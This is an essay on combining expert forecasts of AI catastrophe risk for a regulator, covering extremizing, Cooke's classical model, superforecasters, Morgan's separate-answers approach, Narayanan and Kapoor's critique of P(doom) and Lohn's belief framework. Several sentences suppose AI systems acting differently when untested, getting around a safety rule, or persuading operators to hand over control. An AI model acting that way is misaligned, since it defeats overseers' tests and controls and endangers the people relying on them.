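
Extremizing has a fairly good record. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit a finely tuned aggregation algorithm with part of their team's win over the simple average of the crowd. Theory also supports extremizing. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that, for estimates of quantities, extremizing by a fixed factor can outperform simple averaging. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*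 (2014) finds that when forecasters differ in how much they know, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt, though it isn't guaranteed to help in a given case.

Extremizing the five AI experts' forecasts with a multiplier of 1.5 changes the mean log-odds from −3.09 to −4.63, which gives odds of 0.0098 and a probability of about 1%. The regulator would now leave the rule alone. That would be a mistake if the five had read the same evaluations and arguments, because the 4.4% probability before extremizing would already reflect this evidence and the multiplier would count it again. Experts on AI risk probably share most of their evidence. A panel that has spent weeks exchanging reasons shares even more of it, so extremizing is poorly suited to forecasts from the Delphi method.

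An organiser who extremizes must also choose which point to move the forecast away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found signs of rain, so the adjustment should move the forecast up, away from 20%, whereas moving it away from 50% would lower it. In the pump example the two points were the same. But if the five AI experts all began from a 1% chance of catastrophe and then each found separate evidence, the same multiplier of 1.5 should raise the pooled estimate from 4.4% to about 9%, while moving it away from 50% would lower it to about 1%. Unlike rain, an AI catastrophe has no known base rate, so the organiser has very little evidence for choosing between the two results.

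### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules treat the experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which weights experts by their performance on a test. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. For example, a panel on food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

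On each question the expert names three values, and thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The values divide the possible answers into four bins, which over many questions should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that actually fell into the bins on N questions, the organisers calculate

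T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where an empty bin contributes nothing. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get a T at least this large through bad luck. Statisticians look this up in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

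An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question the organisers take the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extend it, usually by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins occupy, the information score for the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

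and the organisers average it over all the seed questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the pooled answers the highest combined score on the seed questions. The final estimate is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' answers.

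Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have answered ten seed questions, their information scores are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 71% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 0% |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside the ranges Carla was 90% sure of, although she sounds the best informed. Even without a cut-off, she would have received less than 1% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. If Ana, Ben and Carla put the probability of some event at 20%, 5% and 1%, the weighted estimate is 15.7%, compared with 8.7% under equal weights.

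Ten questions make a short test, though. If the organisers had left out one of the four questions on which Ben's range missed the true answer, his calibration score would have been 0.27 instead of 0.10.

### Do the weights help?

The best argument for testing experts is that many of them fail. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. About three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05.

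These differences could be luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each invented "expert" had one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. If the real experts differed only by chance, the panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on questions of the same kind asked in one sitting.

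It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the final estimate. Organisers seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they have to reuse the seed questions to test the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons measured success with the classical model's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. The remedy is cross-validation, in which organisers set the weights using some of the seed questions and compare the pooled answers on the rest.

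Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this issue and left out one question at a time to test it. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

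Cooke also had a good objection to testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke (2017) illustrate it with a coin in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. One expert gives heads 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If a tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores this forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so the procedure penalises performance weights each time.

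Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all possible splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. With a larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that they did better in 42 of 49, a result that would occur less than once in five million tries if the two methods were equally good.

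How much performance weighting helps depends on what the estimate is for. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers had an average calibration score of 0.43 and the equally weighted ones 0.54, so weighting by performance made calibration slightly worse. It still scored better overall because its ranges were much narrower. A decision maker who finds wide ranges unusable would welcome that trade-off, but someone planning for a catastrophe has more reason to worry about a range that is too narrow and might prefer equal weights.

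Much of the benefit may also come from asking experts for ranges. In the salmonella example, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533. When Cooke and colleagues first combined the experts' whole distributions and then took the median, both equal and performance weights gave results close to 200. Across about 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Combining distributions therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, apparently on the same questions used to set the weights.

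Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke replied that the scores are designed to reward honesty over a long series of questions, and that scoring questions one by one gives odd results. He imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second uses the same mix of probabilities, but it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. A standard question-by-question score rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke uses this example to illustrate how badly such scores can track calibration, but the second forecaster is also more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because his forecasts completely separate rainy days from dry ones.

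Another complaint is that the weights are uncertain. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) attributes this point to Bolger and Rowe, and notes that equal weights avoid the problem. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform in their evaluation. But his later data support Bolger and Rowe on this point. In a 2018 panel of 20 experts on ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of 560 different selections of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the selection. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate any particular set of weights.

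The most recent criticism concerns questions that aren't independent. If an unexpected recession falls in the year a panel is forecasting, a well-calibrated economist can get every question about growth, trade and employment wrong at once and look incompetent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the formula for T treats these errors as independent. In simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo's baseline estimate is that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

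### Superforecasters as a form of weighting

Forecasting tournaments are a cruder way to weight people by their record. Between 2011 and 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest in which five university-based groups forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project selected its superforecasters.

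More than 2,200 people took part in the first year. The project randomly assigned them to 12 conditions, which differed in training and in the amount of contact with other forecasters. At the end of the year, it took the five most accurate people from each condition, about the top 2%, and put these 60 into five elite teams of 12. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

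The 60 superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year, which they should have done if they had merely been lucky. On forecasts made in the first week of a question, their average score was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters avoided such a fall two years in a row.

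Some of this success came from working with other very good forecasters. The project put all 60 into elite teams and had no equally accurate group working alone for comparison, so the second-year scores can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of good teammates. Still, a strong first year clearly wasn't just luck.

Colson and Cooke point out that selecting superforecasters amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. That is stricter than most applications of the classical model, but the tournament provided far more data, with 85 questions in the first year alone. It also rewarded people who could forecast a wide range of subjects over a few months, whereas Cooke's experts answer questions from their own field. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for more than 418.

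### Seed questions for AI risk

Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to find seed questions by first describing what they want to know as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. Organisers can then look for similar experiments that someone has run without publishing the results. This could work for parts of an AI risk model. Before asking how often hackers with AI help would get past a company's defences, an organiser could ask the experts to predict what share of simulated attacks a new AI system had completed in tests that its developer has not yet published. The organiser could also ask them to predict METR's time horizon at the end of the year, next year's benchmark scores or the number of incidents reported to a regulator.

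The death of a tenth of humanity has no smaller version with a known outcome that could serve as a seed question. People who think near-term AI questions are good enough reasonably reply that seed questions test the expert and needn't resemble the target. If an expert's 90% ranges for next year's AI capabilities miss half the time, there is little reason to trust that expert's confident 60% about 2050, or a confident 0.1%. Equal weighting also assumes that the experts are equally good, which the shuffling test contradicts for most panels.

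The reply depends on skill at forecasting next year carrying over to forecasting 2050, which needs its own evidence from scored AI forecasts. Even if it does carry over, near-term AI questions may be a weaker test than their number suggests, because most of them depend on how fast the whole field is moving. In a year of surprisingly fast progress, an expert who always expects fast progress would score well on benchmarks, time horizons and company revenue, but those scores would all reflect the same correct expectation. Calleo calculates that if the errors on every pair of seed questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can give more information than about 15 independent ones.

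A test of that size can show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, as it did for Carla. A regulator might therefore use the classical model to justify giving less weight to some of the five experts for general overconfidence. But the model can't directly test the low probabilities on which a 2% threshold depends, because the three values that experts give on each question never involve a probability below 5%. It can't show, for example, whether 0.1% is a better answer than 1%.

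## Keeping the experts' answers apart

Without a test for probabilities this low, a regulator has little basis for deciding how to combine the experts' answers. Under the third view of a divided panel, the regulator leaves the answers as they are and works out what each would mean for the decision. The main advocates of this view include Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith, who interviewed climate scientists with Morgan in the 1990s.

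### Averages that nobody believes

In a study published in 2001, Morgan and two colleagues asked forest experts how a doubling of carbon dioxide would change forest biomass above and below ground. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from Morgan's team for the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that in several cases the experts disagreed even about whether forests would gain or lose carbon. If half of such a panel expected a gain of 20% and the other half a loss of 20%, the average would be no change, which none of them expected.

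Morgan generally prefers to show the range of answers, because if experts rely on very different models of the science, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. For example, one AI expert may think that AI systems will soon do most AI research and that general intelligence will arrive around 2030, while another thinks present methods will stall and expects it in 2070. A government that prepares for the average, 2050, will be twenty years late or twenty years early, depending on which expert is right.

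The CCSP chapter also argues that an expert panel differs from an opinion poll. A poll estimates the average opinion of a population, and a larger random sample makes that estimate more accurate. But the average opinion of climate scientists doesn't determine how the climate behaves, and a single expert with an unusual view may be right while everyone else is wrong. The chapter therefore advises analysts to explore what each expert's view implies for the decision before they consider combining the views. It cites Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) in support, though this is hardly independent support because Keith was on the team behind the report.

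Morgan's way of choosing experts strengthens the argument. He looks for people who together represent all the major perspectives in a field, rather than a representative sample of its experts. The number of panelists who hold a view then depends partly on how hard the organiser looked for them. The mean of the five AI experts' answers is 17.2%. If the organiser adds a second sceptic at 0.1% for balance, the mean falls to 14.4%, even though the panel contains no new view. This is a problem for anyone who averages an AI panel, because there is no agreed list of AI risk experts to sample from. Someone who can't tell which of two theories is right should arguably give each half the weight, however many panelists hold it.

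Averaging causes larger errors when the answers are inputs to a model that multiplies them, as many models of AI-assisted cyberattacks do. Suppose one expert expects skilled groups to make 10 attempts a year and succeed in half of them, while another expects amateurs to make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 0.5% of them. Both expect five successful attacks a year. Averaging the two inputs separately gives 505 attempts and a success rate of about 25%, and therefore roughly 128 successful attacks, more than 25 times what either expert expects.

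Morgan goes a little too far in concluding that organisers should never combine experts' distributions for use in a non-linear model, meaning one whose output isn't proportional to its inputs. If the model has only one uncertain input, an organiser can take the arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions, run the model once, and get the same average result as from running it separately for each expert. Errors arise when organisers average best guesses, or pool several inputs one at a time, which separates each expert's estimates of the different inputs.

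### Interviewing climate scientists one by one

The best-known example of this approach is *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995), a set of interviews. For one of the main questions, each scientist gave a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide.

CCSP describes how interviews of this kind usually work. The organisers spend months writing and testing the questions. They tell the experts that the report will name them but won't link anyone to a particular answer, so that nobody feels pressure to avoid an extreme estimate. The interview normally takes place in the expert's own office, where papers and data are at hand, and the interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest plausible values.

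Morgan illustrates the next steps with a colleague who often drives to the airport. The colleague first says the drive could take at most 45 minutes in normal traffic. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight, so he raises his maximum to 65. For the minimum, he works out that 30 miles at 60 miles an hour takes half an hour, and settles on 25 to 30 minutes. Morgan waits until then to ask about values in between. The colleague gives a 98% chance that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it takes more than 40, which fixes two points on the curve. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start from one tend to stay too close to it.

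The follow-up questions matter a great deal in this example because the colleague's first range would have excluded a drive he had actually made. CCSP finds that asking experts to explain how the true value could fall outside their limits can reduce overconfidence quite effectively. Practice questions, by contrast, seem to have little or no effect, which is worrying for AI risk studies that rely on a few warm-up exercises.

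Morgan usually brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often the expert knows about it but distrusts how the researchers calibrated their instruments. The organiser then learns that the experts disagree about which evidence to trust, and that sending everyone the same papers wouldn't make them agree.

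### One row for each expert

Morgan and Keith drew a separate box plot for each scientist. A line showed the full range of the scientist's distribution, tick marks showed the 95% interval, and a box covered the middle half. One dot marked the best estimate and another the mean. With the plots side by side, a reader could see how unsure each scientist was and how much the scientists disagreed.

All but one of the experts largely agreed on climate sensitivity. A pooled figure could have hidden the one dissenting estimate, just as an average can hide a divided AI panel. The separate plots make the disagreement obvious, so a reader can ask for the dissenting expert's reasons and work out what a precaution would be worth if that expert were right. But the plots don't show whether an outlying expert has noticed something the others missed or made a mistake.

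The scientists disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the difference in temperature between the equator and the poles. CCSP points out that climate sensitivity was more widely discussed. Perhaps years of research had given the scientists good reasons to agree on it, or perhaps they had learned which answer their colleagues considered respectable. The plots fit either explanation. Either way, someone who saw only the answers on climate sensitivity would have overestimated how much the scientists agreed about the climate.

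Separate answers can also show that a consensus is too confident. In 2005 Morgan, Keith and a colleague asked 24 leading experts how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air, alter the planet's energy balance. CCSP compares their 90% ranges with the one in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors agree on a joint assessment. Thirteen of the 24 gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven gave an upper limit above the IPCC's. The IPCC's authors may have had good reasons for a narrower range, but it didn't reflect how unsure many leading researchers were. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan suggests that the IPCC should interview its authors individually before they start on a joint judgement. A safety institute could do the same before its staff write a joint assessment of an AI model.

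In a later study, *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists face to face about three scenarios in which the extra energy trapped by the atmosphere levels off at different amounts. All 14 ranked the response of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Experts who give different answers can therefore still agree on what they most need to know. A panel on AI divided between 1% and 60% might likewise agree that the main unknown is whether AI systems behave the same way when nobody is testing them. A research funder could act on that without waiting for the panel to settle on a number.

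Most of the 14 scientists expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years. If they were right, a government that waited for them to become sure would have waited until at least 2030.

### Running the decision once per expert

The regulator from the previous section can decide without a pooled estimate. Its $1 billion rule halves the risk of a $100 billion loss, so the rule pays for itself if that risk is above 2%. The regulator also considers a light version that costs $100 million and removes a fifth of the risk. The table shows the expected gain from each rule, net of its cost, if a given expert is right.

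| Expert's probability | Full rule ($ billion) | Light rule ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.95 | −0.08 |
| 1% | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 5% | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 20% | +9 | +3.9 |
| 60% | +29 | +11.9 |

Only the views of the experts at 0.1% and 1% would lead the regulator to reject the full rule. The largest gap on the panel, between 20% and 60%, makes no difference, because both experts favour the full rule. The gap between 1% and 5% is only four percentage points, but the decision depends on it. If the regulator can pay for one more study, it should choose one that could help show which of those two estimates is closer to the truth. The final version of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* similarly says that comparing experts helps to identify the data most likely to resolve their differences.

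Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the full rule cost only $40 million, even the expert who put the risk at 0.1% would support it, because halving a 0.1% risk of losing $100 billion is worth $50 million. CCSP, citing Morgan's earlier work on sulphur pollution, notes that deep disagreements can make little difference to a policy, though in other cases they are critical. To find out which is true, an organiser has to run the analysis separately with each expert's answers.

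The regulator can also rule out some options without deciding whom to believe. For example, a third rule that cost $2 billion and removed 40% of the risk would be worse than the full rule under all five views. The light rule is better than doing nothing under four views and loses only $80 million under the fifth. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022) addresses a similar problem in energy research funding, where experts and forecasting methods disagree, making it hard to settle on one set of probabilities.

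The table assumes that all five experts agree about what the rule would do. They may disagree, because people with rival theories of how AI causes a catastrophe will expect different precautions to work. Suppose the expert at 60% thinks the danger comes from AI systems that would get around the rule, so the rule would remove only a hundredth of the risk. It would then prevent an expected loss of $0.6 billion, which is less than it costs, so the most worried person on the panel would oppose it. An organiser who collects only probabilities would count this expert as the rule's strongest supporter. Organisers can avoid this mistake by asking each expert how much the precaution would help and keeping that answer with the same expert's probability.

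### When the experts split on the choice itself

Critics object that readers will average the answers in their heads anyway. Many probably will, and they may do it badly, for instance by giving most weight to the expert with the narrowest range or the one they already agreed with. An organiser who publishes a pooled estimate at least has to state the rule used to combine the answers. Organisers can reduce the problem by printing what each view implies for the decision, as in the table above, because readers can't easily average "adopt" and "reject". They could also print a pooled figure next to the separate answers, which would still preserve everything Morgan wants to keep.

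The more serious objection is that someone eventually has to choose. Kelly (2016) points out in *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty* that climate models can differ about future sea levels, but a seawall has to have one height. A builder can sometimes reduce the problem by laying foundations that would support a higher wall later, much as the regulator can begin with the light rule. But the regulator still has to decide whether the light rule is enough, and the experts at 1% and 5% disagree about that too.

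Morgan's approach includes no method for settling such a split. The regulator could choose the option whose worst mistake is smallest. That favours the full rule, because adopting it wastes at most $0.95 billion, while rejecting it could forgo $29 billion. But this method lets the most alarmed member of any panel decide nearly every question, and an organiser could get any precaution approved by adding another pessimist to the panel.

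A better reply is to ask how much credence each side would need. Between the experts at 0.1% and 60%, the full rule would be worth its cost if the higher estimate had more than about a 3% chance of being right. Between the experts at 1% and 5%, the higher estimate would need more than a 25% chance. Answering these questions in effect pools the two views with unequal weights, so keeping the answers apart only postpones that step. The delay is still useful because the regulator now needs to judge only whether a weight is above or below a known threshold. In the first case, almost any doubt about the sceptic is enough to justify the full rule. In the second, the regulator would have to read both experts' reasons and take responsibility for believing one more than the other.

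## The case that AI risk probabilities are too weak to use

If the regulator believes the expert who says 5% and adopts the $1 billion rule, the companies that have to pay for it will want to know why 5% is a better estimate than 1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can tell them. In their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

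Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in October 2026, soon after such numbers had made headlines. A political scientist describes in *We're all going to die?*, on the blog hegemon, how a 10% estimate from an Anthropic researcher started a "bidding war" in which people cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. In Normal Tech's new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor write that these estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They think the estimates have a misleading effect, though they don't accuse forecasters of intending it.

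Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is narrower than the title may suggest. They largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that can't repeat, such as a Mars landing before 2050. They also favour forecasts of AI's performance on tests and its effects on jobs or military spending, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But they want such questions to measure something that matters. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

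### Car accidents, asteroids and AI

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, though Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro could be classed as one of many failed negotiations or one of a few forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

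Smaller AI disasters might eventually supply a better reference class. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that forecasts AI-caused losses from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. Its AI forecasters put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which people will be able to observe. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

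A trend like this does work for asteroids, because large and small impacts obey the same physics. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Sometimes theory is enough without any past cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that physicists in 1942 worried an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it.

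Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Some researchers estimate how much computing power general intelligence would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain uses. Even if that assumption is right, we can't infer from it whether people would keep control of such a system.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, for example that an AI system might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Hinton seems to agree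 that the evidence is weak. Harford quotes him as saying that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

These arguments are strong against treating an estimate of extinction risk like an insurer's estimate, but weaker against estimates of lesser harms. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure some parts of a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, such as the success rate at each step.

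A reader of their essay raised a further problem that would remain even if the estimates were accurate. Forecasters can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact without considering human action, but people build AI, so forecasters have to assume something about what those people will do. An expert might say 1% because she expects governments to impose strict rules. If a regulator then decides against rules because of her 1%, it removes the basis for her estimate. The MIT panel's two scenarios, one with new protections and one without, partly address this problem.

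### Why a good track record may not help

People sometimes trust forecasters who can't explain an estimate but have often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record doesn't justify this trust for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast different sets of events, and in each set the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

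G may exaggerate the rarest risks ten-thousandfold, but this hardly affects G's score. Only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and G loses about 0.01 or less on each of those under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Averaged over all events, the gap between F and G is therefore at most around 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck also moves the average score, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. A 95% chance of seeing F score better than G would require on the order of 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, the gap is closer to 0.01³, and the number rises to about a trillion.

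Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates such risks. This goes too far, because the number of events needed depends on how they set up the test. If F and G forecast the same events, and a judge scored only those to which F gave less than 1%, roughly 1,100 events would be enough under the logarithmic score. A cruder test needs even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens.

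But nobody can observe 300 independent opportunities for an AI catastrophe. A record built on elections and benchmark scores wouldn't reveal G's fault either, as they say. The regulator therefore can't use an ordinary track record to choose between an expert who estimates 1% and one who estimates one in a million, and it faces the same kind of choice between 0.1% and 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. In earlier research on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in a new tournament could start from the published medians of the last one, and their answers would converge without anyone having learned anything.

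They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who becomes an AI expert or a forecaster and partly because of the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens. They argue that forecasters who are unsure between a low and a high estimate will therefore lean towards the high one. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 4% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 2%. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the regulator's expected loss depends on the same average.

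### Reasons that other people could accept

A government that uses a risk estimate to restrict what people may do has to explain the estimate, because people can't ignore the restriction as they can ignore a tipster's odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Many companies and researchers would lose something they value, and the government would have to justify this with a number that its own forecasters can't explain.

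This argument is separate from the one about accuracy. Even if the expert who estimated 5% were right, the regulator would owe the companies a reason, and trusting that expert is a poor reason when other experts estimate 0.1%. The argument doesn't apply to private decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find the forecasts useful.

They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

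### Stars on a half-hidden die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks a single probability describes this risk poorly, but he wants experts to report more numbers. He separates randomness from ignorance with an example in which someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the person also doesn't know what is on the other three sides.

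Lohn describes such a position with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the star they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He then defines

- Belief = C, the strength of the evidence for the event, here 1/6
- Plausibility = C + I, whatever the evidence against it leaves open, here 4/6
- probability = C/(C + N), here 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the person has seen.

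Experts with very different amounts of evidence can give the same probability. An expert who assigns 0.25 to C, 0.75 to N and 0 to ignorance gives 25%. So does one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, despite having almost no evidence either way. Experts with the same Belief in catastrophe can also give very different probabilities. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a worried group put AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05% and differed only in how much evidence they thought they had against catastrophe. The study didn't ask about this evidence, so nobody knows whether that was the case.

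An analyst can also adjust for an expert's reliability. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has a Belief of 80% in Mustard's guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right. Similarly, an analyst who considers an AI expert 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance.

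Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign weights of 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If each treats the remaining weight as ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule drops the contradiction and scales up the rest, for a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, for a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

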